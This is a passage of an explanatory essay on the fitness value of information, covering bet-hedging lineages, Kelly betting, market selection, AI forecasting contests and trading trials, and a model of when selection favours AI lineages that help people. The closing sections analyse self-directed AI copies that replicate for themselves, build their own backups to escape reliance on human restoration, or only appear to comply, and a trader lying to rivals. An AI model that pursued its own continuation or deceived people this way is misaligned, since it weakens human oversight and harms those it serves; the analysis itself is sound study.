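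With a perfect cue, the growth rate is ½ log₂ 5 + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.95 bits. The cue still carries 1 bit of information, but it raises the growth rate by only about 0.65 bits.

This is because both forms are already partly hedged. The wet-year form leaves as many offspring as a mixture of 5/7 wet-year specialists and 2/7 dry-year specialists from the first example. The dry-year form matches a mixture of 1/7 wet-year and 6/7 dry-year specialists. By combining the two forms, a lineage can match any mixture with between 1/7 and 5/7 wet-year specialists. An even split is within that range, so an uninformed lineage loses nothing. A lineage that knew a wet year was coming would do best with only wet-year specialists, which leave 7 offspring each, but the best form available leaves only 5.

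This also shows that a cue is worth all of its bits only if the lineage can match the probabilities both before the cue and after every possible cue. The table gives the rise in growth for cues of different accuracy, with wet and dry years equally likely.

| How often the cue is right | Mutual information (bits) | Value if a mismatch is fatal | Value with payoffs 5, 1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
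| 60% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The farmer with these payoffs gained nothing from the 60% forecast, because the forecast never changed which crop was better on average. The lineage gains the full 0.03 bits, because it already hedges and can shift its proportions a little each year.

At the other end of the table, raising accuracy from 90% to 100% adds 0.47 bits of information but only 0.20 bits of growth. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) reports that in a related model, each additional bit raises growth by less than the one before.

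Information adds the least growth per bit when one environment is so common that the lineage doesn't hedge. If 90% of years are wet, every member should be the wet-year form. A perfect cue then carries 0.47 bits but adds only 0.16 to the growth rate, because it helps only in the one year in ten that isn't wet.

A cue can therefore raise a lineage's long-run growth rate by at most the mutual information between the cue and the environment. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove this for perfect cues by comparing two lineages. Lineage A detects the cue and responds in the best way. Lineage B detects nothing, but for each possible cue c, which occurs with probability P(c), a fraction P(c) of B's members always develop as A's members would after c. When the cue is c, that fraction of B has developed in the same way as A, so B's growth factor is at least P(c) times A's. Over many years, B's growth rate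 falls short of A's by at most the entropy of the cue, whatever the payoffs are. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues extend the proof to imperfect cues, for which the limit is the mutual information.

Bergstrom and Lachmann note that a biologist who measures how much information a signal carries can put an upper limit on its effect on fitness without knowing what the signal means.

### Bacteria that hedge

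Some bacteria appear to hedge against antibiotics. An antibiotic kills most cells in a genetically identical population, but a small fraction, called persisters, survive because they were dormant. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, give two reasons to think that the cells are not simply reacting to the drug. Some were dormant before the treatment began, and many cells never become dormant.

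In a simplified model, a growing cell divides in two without antibiotic and dies with it, while a dormant cell survives either way but doesn't divide. If antibiotic is present in each generation with probability p, below one half, keeping a fraction 2p of the cells dormant maximizes long-run growth. With antibiotic in one generation out of ten, a fifth of the cells should be dormant, and the population then grows at 0.53 bits per generation. A perfect sensor would raise this to 0.90 bits, a gain of 0.37 bits from a cue that carries 0.47 bits of information.

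The mathematics is better established than the evidence from nature. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues say that the best field studies, such as those of desert plants, find about as much variation as the theory predicts. But it is often hard to tell whether organisms are varying at random or responding to an unnoticed cue. Genetically identical cells can also differ for reasons unrelated to hedging, such as a division of labour. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests using chemostats, vessels that keep microbes growing under controlled conditions, to study the fitness value of information directly.

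### Three assumptions

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the equality between growth and mutual information: individuals inherit no information about past environments, all receive the same cue, and only the perfectly adapted survive. The paper then relaxes each in turn.

Inherited information matters when one year resembles the next. If a mismatch is fatal, everyone alive has parents with the phenotype that suited last year, so an individual that inherits its parent's phenotype has a record of last year's weather. If each year has an 80% chance of being like the one before, this record alone is worth 0.28 bits.

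A cue that is right 80% of the time now adds only about 0.18 bits, because some of what it reveals was already predictable from last year. Rivoire and Leibler show that the right measure in such cases is directed information, which counts only what the cues reveal in time to act on. Ordinary mutual information between the whole history of cues and the whole history of environments is larger because it also includes information that arrives too late to use, such as what next year's cue reveals about this year's weather.

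Without the second assumption, the gain in growth rate can exceed the information each individual has about the environment. In the first worked example, suppose each plant senses the coming year for itself and is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent from plant to plant. If each plant follows its own reading, 80% of them have the right phenotype every year. The growth rate is then 2.31 + log₂ 0.8, or about 1.99 bits, which is 0.68 bits more than without any cue, even though each reading carries only 0.28 bits about the environment. After ten generations, the lead over an uninformed lineage would be about 110-fold, instead of the sevenfold lead that a gain of 0.28 bits would give.

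When a shared cue is wrong, it misleads the whole lineage in the same year, so the lineage has to keep a reserve of the other phenotype. Independent errors provide that reserve automatically, because a fifth of the plants get it wrong every year whatever the weather. The gain in long-run growth is still limited, but by the mutual information between the environment and whatever the plants are all sensing. Here they are sensing the environment itself, so the limit is 1 bit.

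Rivoire and Leibler point out that this has no counterpart in Kelly's story, where one gambler receives the message and decides all the bets. Copies of one AI model tend to fail together, so they are probably more like the gambler than the plants, and a million copies may gain little more from a cue than one copy would. A lineage of more varied models could do better even if none of them was more accurate.

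The third assumption, that only the perfectly adapted survive, fails in the example with payoffs 5, 1, 1 and 3. The value of a cue then depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities, and if the cue is shared, the mutual information is only an upper limit on that value. If all three assumptions fail, there is generally no simple formula for the growth rate.

### Bits about the wrong things

Relaxing the third assumption also shows why irrelevant facts, such as the time of sunrise on Mars, are worth nothing. Rivoire and Leibler use the example of a horse race in which only bets on the winner pay. Five equally matched horses can finish in 120 different orders, so a wire that reports the full order carries about 6.9 bits, but the gambler gets just as rich with a wire that reports only the winner, which carries about 2.3 bits.

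The equality holds in the simplest model because each environment there calls for a different phenotype, so any information about which environment is coming is relevant. It doesn't show that every bit helps in general. *The Physics of Life* treats the fitness value of information as a kind of semantic information, which is measured by what it does for the system that has it. To apply the theorem to an AI lineage, we would first have to identify which differences in its surroundings call for different actions. For an adviser whose income depends on renewals, these might include a customer's mood but not the customer's pension.

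### What sensing costs

The theorem gives the most that a cue could be worth, but it leaves out the energy needed to build and run a sense organ to detect it. In *Minimal informational requirements for fitness*, Moffett and Eckford (2021) ask instead how little information a population needs to reach a given growth rate.

Moffett and Eckford borrow from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression. An engineer who compresses a photograph accepts some loss of quality, called distortion, in exchange for a smaller file. Moffett and Eckford treat growth lost to poor sensing as the distortion, and calculate the fewest bits a population needs to keep that loss below a chosen level. These minimums form a curve that no population can fall below. A population above the curve wastes information, either because its sensors collect the wrong bits or because its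 members respond badly to what they sense.

If plants sense independently, the two kinds of year are equally likely, and a mismatch is fatal, a perfect sensor provides 1 bit of information. A sensor that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits, yet the population's growth rate is only 0.32 bits lower than with a perfect sensor. Roughly the first quarter of the information therefore provides about two-thirds of the benefit.

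If acquiring information slows growth substantially, the best sensor may be one that makes mistakes. Suppose each bit of sensing reduces the growth rate by half a bit. After this reduction, a perfect sensor raises the growth rate by 0.50, a 90% accurate sensor by 0.58 and an 80% accurate sensor by 0.54. The best accuracy is about 90%, and a lineage that evolved more accurate senses would grow more slowly. Moffett and Eckford prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how much sensing reduces growth, there is a single best level of accuracy, though they add that evolution need not reach it.

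They also model bacteria such as *Enterococci*, which can detect the antibiotic vancomycin and switch on resistance genes. The genes slow growth when the antibiotic is absent, so cells can benefit from sensing whether it is present. But if antibiotics are rare enough, the best strategy without a sensor is to leave the genes off in every cell, and a poor sensor is too unreliable to make any other strategy better. Improving such a sensor brings no benefit until it is accurate enough to change what some of the cells do. A lineage might therefore never evolve a good sensor if it first had to spend resources on a useless one.

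### Ten generations or a thousand

A long-run growth rate describes what almost certainly happens eventually, but a real lineage may die out or lose its habitat long before then. Lacoste and colleagues estimate that chance outweighs growth for roughly the first (σ/Λ)² generations, where Λ is the growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of the log growth factor from one generation to the next.

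The same rule applies to one lineage's lead over another. In the first worked example, a lineage with the shared 80% cue gains 0.68 bits on an uninformed rival when the cue is right and loses 1.32 when it is wrong, so (σ/Λ)² is about 8 generations. After ten generations the typical lead is sevenfold, but there is still a 12% chance that the informed lineage is behind. With a 60% cue, (σ/Λ)² is about 97 generations, or about 24 years even at the fastest pace Lo and Zhao suggest for AI. Selection could therefore take decades to reliably favour a small advantage in information, even if all the other conditions held.

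*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) criticises biologists for relying on the infinite long run. The strategy with the highest long-run growth rate can involve severe losses that a small population may not survive. Many gamblers find Kelly's stakes too risky and bet only a fraction of what the formula recommends, which reduces both the growth rate and the swings in their wealth.

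Tal and Tran then show that Kelly's strategy largely survives their criticism. They model a contest between two lineages that start at random sizes, each scored by its chance of being the larger after a fixed number of generations. However short the contest, the strategy with the highest long-run growth rate is the only one that is a best reply to itself. This remains true when there is a small risk of extinction. If the risk is high, the best strategy can change, and there may be several or none.

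This guarantee is limited because, against a rival that uses another strategy, a different reply may be more likely to win over a short period. But it means the growth rate is a reasonable guide for large lineages, even over limited times. It is a poor guide for lineages close to dying out, which might include a new AI product with a few months' funding.

### Lineages that affect one another

In all these models, a lineage's growth depends only on the environment and its own strategy, not on what its rivals do. Moffett and Eckford consider this assumption too restrictive, along with the assumption of unlimited growth. Rivoire and Leibler leave for later work communication between individuals and cases in which one population is part of another's environment. An AI adviser and its customers would be such a case.

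Kelly's own example shows why this matters. Lacoste and colleagues rewrite the gambler's growth rate, when the bookmaker takes no cut, as

D(p‖r) − D(p‖b),

where p is the true chances, r is the chances implied by the bookmaker's odds and b is how the gambler divides the money. The gambler gets richer only by being closer to the truth than the bookmaker is. Kelly observed that when many people bet on an outcome, its odds shorten. If every gambler had the same wire, their bets would move the odds until r was as accurate as b, and the wire would no longer make any of them richer.

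## Whether markets favour accurate predictors

Kelly's gambler bets at odds that a bookmaker has set, but in a financial market the traders' own bids set the prices, and one trader's gain can be another's loss. Many economists have therefore expected traders who predict well to take money from those who predict badly, until the accurate traders own nearly everything and prices match their beliefs.

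The market selection hypothesis holds that markets favour accurate predictors. Economists usually trace it to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, though Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, say the credit to Friedman is mistaken. Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of it in 2000 under two main conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event they might disagree about, and traders must be equally patient about spending their money. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the proof to any economy with a Pareto optimal outcome, one where no change could help one person without hurting another.

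If the hypothesis holds for AI, the market selects for accuracy among trading systems that reinvest their profits, without anyone having to rate their answers.

### Two traders and one bet

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening in each round. One contract pays a dollar if it happens and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. Two traders start with equal wealth. The first correctly believes the chance is 70%, and the second believes it is 60%. Both follow Kelly's rule, so each round they divide all their wealth between the contracts in proportion to their beliefs.

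The first contract is then priced at 65 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, the first trader's wealth rises by about 8% and the second's falls by about 8%. If it doesn't, the first loses about 14% and the second gains about 14%. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 7/6 if the event happens and by 3/4 if it doesn't.

The price doesn't affect these ratios, because both traders pay it. If p is the true distribution and b₁ and b₂ are the two traders' beliefs, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

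D(p‖b₂) − D(p‖b₁)

per round. This is the biological result again, with the traders' beliefs in place of the lineages' strategies.

The first trader's relative entropy is zero. The second's is

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.031 bits.

After 100 rounds the gap is typically 3.1 bits, which makes the accurate trader almost nine times as rich as the other. By then the price has risen to about 69 cents. Luck still matters, since the accurate trader has a 16% chance of being behind. After only 20 rounds, that chance is 39%.

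Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would. Someone who gave the two beliefs equal odds at the start and updated after each round would always arrive at a probability equal to the market price. The price therefore reflects the results of past rounds, even though neither trader learns from them. But in this example the price can't end up more accurate than the better trader's belief. If the two had believed 60% and 55%, the price would have settled at 60 cents.

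### How an accurate trader can lose

The accurate trader's advantage of 0.031 bits is the same as a 2.2% difference in growth per round. The less accurate trader can cancel this advantage by reinvesting 2.2% more of its wealth each round.

Suppose the accurate trader spends 5% of its wealth every round and reinvests 95%. A rival who believes 60% but reinvests 97.1% keeps pace in the long run. If the rival reinvests 98%, it ends up with almost all the wealth and the price settles at 60 cents, permanently wrong. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index,

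log₂ β − D(p‖b),

where β is the trader's discount factor, which in this example equals the share of wealth it reinvests. (They use natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market dies out. For AI trading systems, β would depend on the owner. A system whose owner withdraws the profits can lose to a slightly worse one whose owner leaves them in.

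When two traders with different beliefs tie for the highest index, each goes through periods of owning nearly everything, and the price never stops swinging between their beliefs.

A trader with accurate beliefs can also bet badly. Suppose a trader knows an event has a 70% chance but puts 90% of its money on it. The relative entropy of its bets is 0.22 bits, so it loses to a trader who wrongly believes the chance is 60% and bets accordingly. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) describes an early result of this kind. When all traders save at the same rate, the market selects for a particular way of dividing a portfolio, and traders with correct beliefs can vanish because they have the wrong attitude to risk. In Sandroni's model, traders also choose how much to save, and their attitude to risk no longer affects whether they survive. This result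 requires traders to choose consistently, which an AI system may not do.

The hypothesis holds less well when markets are incomplete. An accurate trader can take money from an inaccurate one only if they disagree about the value of some available contract. Suppose the only contract pays out if it rains. Two traders who agree about rain but disagree about snow make the same bets, so the one who is right about snow earns no more than the one who is wrong. Coury and Sciubba show that, in general, when there are fewer securities than possible outcomes, many different beliefs, some of them far from the truth, lead to the same trades. They also construct markets in which a trader who is both wrong and impatient survives, and in which prices would change if that trader learned the truth.

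Prediction errors can even help a trader. Blume and Easley mention an incomplete market in which an overly optimistic trader comes to dominate because they save too much.

All these results describe a fixed set of traders over an infinite future. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) let traders die and replaced them with newcomers who start with random opinions and ignore past events. The traders bet on a signal whose true probability is the average opinion of all living traders. The signal might be whether an influential journalist who tends to follow the public mood writes an optimistic article.

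The traders in this model never stop disagreeing, even though markets are complete. Some become very rich because their bold bets happen to succeed. The price follows these traders' opinions because it weights opinions by wealth. It does not reveal the true probability, which depends on everyone's opinions equally. When Bouchaud and Farmer instead let 500,000 traders live forever, almost all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds.

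It's unclear how much of this would apply to AI. Most events don't depend on public opinion as directly as the journalist's article does. A new trading system can also train on its predecessors' full records, so it doesn't have to start from a random opinion. But products don't last long, and luck has a large effect on how well a lineage does if it lasts only 20 rounds.

### Traders who learn

The traders in the two-trader example never change their beliefs, but *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of trader that do.

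A Bayesian learner starts with a list of models, such as "the chance is 60%", "70%" and "85%". After each round it shifts weight towards the models that gave a higher probability to what happened. A no-regret learner adjusts its bets in response to its gains and losses, without a list of models, using an algorithm that limits its regret. Regret is the gap between the learner's log wealth and the log wealth it would have had under the best fixed division of its money, chosen with hindsight.

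Easley and colleagues show that, apart from any difference in starting wealth, the gap in log wealth between two traders equals the difference in their regrets. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

If the Bayesian's list of candidate models includes the true one, the Bayesian's expected regret stays below a fixed limit. A good no-regret algorithm guarantees only that its regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Its average regret per round falls towards zero, which computer scientists would normally count as success, but its total regret rises without limit and its share of the market falls towards zero.

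The result reverses if the truth is missing from the list. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the Bayesian considers only 60% and 85%. It becomes certain of 60%, the closer of the two in relative entropy, and then loses 0.031 bits per round, or 31 bits between rounds 1,000 and 2,000. A learner whose regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds loses no more in those thousand rounds than it did between rounds 100 and 200. The Bayesian's share therefore goes to zero, however small its error.

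Bayesian learning is also fragile in other ways. If the learner makes tiny random errors in how it weighs new evidence against old, it never settles on the right model, even when the errors average out to zero. And if the world changes after many rounds, the learner may have put so little weight on the newly correct model that it takes a very long time to recover. Easley and colleagues suggest always keeping a little weight on every model. Alternatively, the trader can simulate a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian one and switch to it if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

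Keeping an open mind also puts a trader at a disadvantage. A Bayesian trader that considers every possible probability will eventually find the true one, but it learns more slowly than a trader that considers only a few probabilities, including the true one, and the faster learner drives it out of the market. Market selection therefore favours narrow assumptions that happen to be right, but a trader can't be sure beforehand that its own are.

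### AI systems in forecasting contests

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

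The scores were fairly close on 20 August, when a bot called laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

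Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A typical question from the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each round. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

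| Round | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result is effectively a tie, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Individually, people still had a slight advantage, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

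In the same contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the best ten. Averaging all the bots' forecasts did much worse than giving all the weight to the bots with the best scores, which is roughly what a market does over time. Some of the difference may be due to luck, if Metaculus picked the ten by their scores on the same questions.

A good forecasting score does not guarantee a profit, because a trader has to beat the market price. AI systems have not clearly done so on the benchmark ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, and the forecasters are given the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus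 (2026) compared 527 forecasters with those prices. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Dominus's figures give the objection some support.

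A trader can also survive by copying the price. In the two-trader market, suppose a third trader always buys equal numbers of both contracts. One of each costs a dollar together and pays a dollar whatever happens, so without fees this trader never gains or loses. It keeps its share of the wealth while the trader who believes 60% goes broke. Market selection therefore removes traders who bet on false beliefs, but not those who know nothing and copy the price.

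### AI systems that bet

Trading is the closest thing AI has to the biological model, because a trader can multiply its profit by staking it on the next bet, which isn't possible with a contest score. *Prediction Arena*, a benchmark from April 2026, gives language models real money to trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. The paper describes the result as "natural selection pressure", because models that predict accurately profit and the others lose money.

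So far the published results are mostly losses. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a trial in which six frontier models each traded on Kalshi for 57 days, starting with $10,000. All six lost money, between 16% and 31% of their starting sum. Selection among the six would favour the model that lost least, but it too would eventually be eliminated if it kept losing at that rate.

*Beyond Forecasting* argues that developers should separate making a forecast from acting on it. Its system, Raven-Agent, can use a language model's forecasts, but fixed programs that the model can't override choose the trades, set their size and limit the risk. This fits the theory, since a trader who knows the true probability can still lose by betting too much. Losses could also come from fees or from trading at prices that were already accurate, so the Kalshi results don't show that the models forecast badly.

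In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), language-model agents traded US shares and funds every hour from November 2025, each starting with $10,000 of simulated money. The paper reports that models with excellent financial knowledge often struggled to trade well. Conversely, selection for trading profits could produce systems that trade well but are no better at explaining finance.

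Private traders report better results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a conference where the founder of a forecasting company said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is nearly 16 doublings, or more than two a month. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But founders whose AI lost everything have less reason to talk about it, so these reports may not be representative, and growth that fast must slow once the bets are large enough to move the price.

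The published losses may be out of date. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the Metaculus bots narrowed their gap with the professionals from 20 points to about one. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

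### Keeping the forecast private

Trading is the strongest case of selection for accuracy in AI. A trading system's profits depend on how events turn out, so it can't earn them by pleasing a rater, and they directly fund its growth. But the system makes its predictions for its own use and doesn't need to share them.

In the two-trader example, the accurate trader gains 0.031 bits per round because the other one is wrong. If it told its rival the true chance and the rival believed it, both would bet 70% and the advantage would fall to zero. Lying would pay much better. If the accurate trader could persuade its rival that the chance was 50%, its advantage would almost quadruple, to 0.12 bits per round. (A trader who has already bought and wants to resell at a higher price may have a reason to spread the truth.)

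The market still reveals some information. As the accurate trader grows richer, the price moves from 65 cents towards 70, so anyone can get a better forecast for free. The trader isn't paid for this forecast, and makes less on each bet as the price becomes more accurate. Traders therefore have a reason to hide what they know for as long as they can, by placing small orders or spreading their orders out.

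Suppose the company behind the sound adviser also trades with its own money. If the adviser forecasts that a share will rise, its customers would benefit from hearing this at once, but the company would make more by buying first and telling them later.

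## When informing others pays the informer

A customer who gets good information can afford to pay for it. Suppose a gambler like Kelly's, betting at even money, rents a wire that is right 80% of the time. The wire raises the growth rate of the gambler's money by 0.28 bits per bet. The gambler could therefore pay up to 17.5% of the money before every bet and still do no worse than without the wire.

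The growth theorem limits what the information is worth to its user, but it doesn't determine how much of that value reaches the wire's owner. The gambler might pay 17%, or 1%, or might get the same messages free from a neighbour. A lineage of AI advisers gains from informing people only if enough of their benefit comes back to that lineage rather than to its rivals.

### When the listener has something to tell

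An informer may get information in return. *Cooperation and antagonism in information exchange in a growth scenario* (Burgos and Polani, 2015) models two species of bacteria that live in the same place. The environment has four equally likely states, so its entropy is 2 bits, and each species can sense only one of the two bits. At each step, cells with a phenotype that suits the current state double and the others die. A population with no information halves at each step, and one with full information doubles.

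A single cell reads its bit with 85% accuracy, which gives it 0.39 bits of information. A message from another cell of its own species adds only 0.21 bits, because the two readings overlap, while a message from a cell of the other species adds 0.39.

Cells always share what they sense with their own species, but each species can choose whether to share it with the other. Sending a message does no direct harm to the sender. It helps the other species grow, and a larger population can send more information back. But both species eat the same food, and the other species eats more of it when it is better informed.

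Burgos and Polani calculate whether sharing information or withholding it makes a species grow faster two steps later. When food is plentiful, sharing never slows a species' growth, and it speeds growth if the other species shares back. When food is scarce, withholding is the best choice whatever the other species does. In between, the best choice depends on the other species, and in some cases sharing helps a species because it raises the other's mortality. Burgos and Polani compare this to two software companies, which might both gain from publishing their code while demand is high but keep it secret when they are competing for the same customers.

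Like the hungry bacteria, the two traders who disagreed about a 70% chance could each grow only at the other's expense. An adviser and its customers can usually grow without harming each other. The customers also know things the adviser doesn't, such as whether last year's advice worked, and the adviser can improve if they tell it.

However, the bacterial model has only one other species to inform, while a customer can take advice from one company and report the results to another. An adviser in a market with rivals therefore needs customers who can identify which adviser helped them and reward that one. The model also assumes that messages are always true and understood.

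### A model of help and repayment

Lo and Zhao work out how accurate this repayment has to be. In each generation, every copy of an AI model takes one of two actions. An aligned copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on its own replication. "Aligned" refers only to a copy's behavior. The lineage passes on a probability of taking the aligned action, called the aligned share.

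Most generations are normal. In these, a self-directed copy yields m copies in the next generation, and an aligned copy yields m(1 − c). But with probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in the shared weights or a power failure, and copies survive only if something restores them. The lineage itself can restore h_A copies for each existing one, and people can restore h_H more for each copy they choose to support. People can also reward copies in normal generations, by a fraction B of the normal yield m.

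Everything then depends on which copies people support. They support an aligned copy with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities is

r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

If people choose at random, s is one half and r is zero. If they never make a mistake, both are 1. The table gives the average number of copies that each copy leaves.

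| Action | In a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

In a lineage with aligned share f, that fraction of the copies follows the top row and the rest follow the bottom row. The lineage therefore has one growth factor in shock generations and another in normal ones. Its long-run growth rate is p times the logarithm of the first plus (1 − p) times the logarithm of the second. Selection favours the aligned share that maximises this rate, just as it favours the best division of a plant's seeds between wet and dry years.

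### When repayment covers the cost

If s is one half, the best value for the aligned share is zero, because rivals gain as much from the help as the lineage that gave something up to provide it.

Suppose the sound adviser's lineage spends 5% of its resources on research for its customers. The customers prosper, and their extra spending multiplies every AI lineage's growth factor by 1.2. If the pleasant adviser's lineage would otherwise have stayed the same size, it now grows by a factor of 1.2 per cycle, and the sound adviser's grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14. Both grow faster than they would have without the extra spending, but the sound adviser's lineage still loses the same 5% relative to its rival in each cycle. After 50 cycles, its size relative to its rival has fallen to about 8% of what it was.

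At the other extreme, selection favours full alignment if s is above one half and

rB ≥ c.

An aligned copy gives up a fraction c of its normal yield and can expect rB more in rewards than a self-directed copy. If rB is at least c, helping loses nothing in normal times and still brings more support in a shock. If c is 5% and targeting is 90% accurate, r is 0.8, so a reward B of 6.25% is enough. If targeting is 60% accurate, r is only 0.2 and B has to be 25%.

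Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that makes a bird help its sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. This works because siblings often share the gene, so the benefit reaches other copies of it. People and AI systems share no genes, so people's judgment has to direct the benefit back to the helpful lineage. Hendrycks doubted that kinship or reciprocity would make AI systems generous towards people. Under the model's condition, something like kinship could make them generous, though the condition depends on how well people judge.

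### Helpfulness as insurance

Help can also pay when the normal rewards don't cover its cost, because it acts as insurance against shocks. Suppose people give no rewards in normal times, never make a mistake about whom to restore, and are the lineage's only means of recovery. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock wipes it out. A lineage with aligned share f keeps a fraction f of its copies eligible for restoration and gives up a fraction cf of its normal growth. Apart from terms that don't depend on f, its long-run growth rate is

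p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf),

which is highest when f = p/c. If shocks come in 2% of generations and helping costs 5%, the best aligned share is 40%.

In a run of 100 generations with two shocks, a mixture does best. A lineage with an aligned share of 40% ends up more than three times as large as either one that always helps or one with a share of 10%. The fully helpful lineage loses the full 5% in each of the 98 normal generations, while the 10% lineage loses much more than the 40% lineage in the two shocks.

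The full formula, when rB is less than c and s is above one half, is

f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance. Leakage is the reduction because people sometimes restore copies that didn't help, which gives those copies insurance without the premium. Substitution is the reduction because the lineage can restore some copies itself.

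The table gives the selected aligned share for the same shocks and costs, if the lineage can't restore itself.

| Targeting accuracy | No normal-time reward | Reward of 3% | Reward of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 28% | 65% | 100% |
| 80% | 7% | 30% | 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without rewards, the selected share falls to zero when targeting accuracy drops to about 77.5%. In this example, people who support the right copies three times out of four therefore provide no incentive to help them, even though they do much better than chance. At 90% accuracy, a regular reward of just 3% more than doubles the selected share, although it offsets only about half the loss from helping.

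### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage that can recover by itself needs people less. At 90% accuracy and no normal-time reward, the aligned share falls from 28% to zero once the lineage's own restoration capacity exceeds about 23% of human capacity. Even perfect targeting can't preserve any alignment once the lineage's capacity exceeds about 41% of human capacity. The lineage could still benefit a great deal from human restoration at that point, but too little of the benefit would depend on having helped.

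Selection may also favour building up this capacity. At 90% accuracy and a 5% cost, resources used to help people provide 16 times as much protection as the same fraction of resources would if r and c were equal. Lo and Zhao show that if the lineage can get more protection by putting resources into its own backups, selection favours switching entirely from helping people to doing that.

Growth alone can have a similar effect. If people can restore only a fixed total number of copies, each copy's share of human restoration capacity shrinks as the AI population grows. The lineage's own capacity per copy may stay the same, but it increases relative to what people provide. A lineage that can grow without human restoration eventually reaches the size at which selection no longer favours helping.

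Accurate targeting could also disappear, because it depends on people evaluating copies carefully. Suppose careful evaluators support the right copies 90% of the time and everyone else chooses at random. In the example with no rewards, selection favours any alignment only if more than about 69% of people are careful. Careful evaluators spend time and money checking, so if everyone benefits equally from the resulting AI, those who don't check do better. Careful evaluation is then a public good, and selection among people eliminates it.

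Evaluators may get some benefits that others don't, and in the model these benefits grow as AI becomes more aligned. Careful evaluation can therefore sustain itself if enough people already do it, and fail if too few do. With advice, the benefit of evaluating may instead shrink as advisers improve. A customer who tests ten advisers gains a lot if only one is sound, but if nine are sound, a customer who picks at random will probably do fine. People might then check less, which would let worse advisers back in.

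Customers could pay a consumer organisation to test advisers for all of them, or a government could fund the tests through taxes, so evaluation doesn't have to depend on selection among individuals. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human institutions are more complex than their model. Testing also has risks, since imperfect penalties can favour AI systems that only appear to comply.

### When some help isn't enough

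The aligned share that makes an AI lineage grow fastest need not be the share that people need. In Lo and Zhao's model of the human population, aligned activity raises human growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, the share people need is

harm/(benefit + harm),

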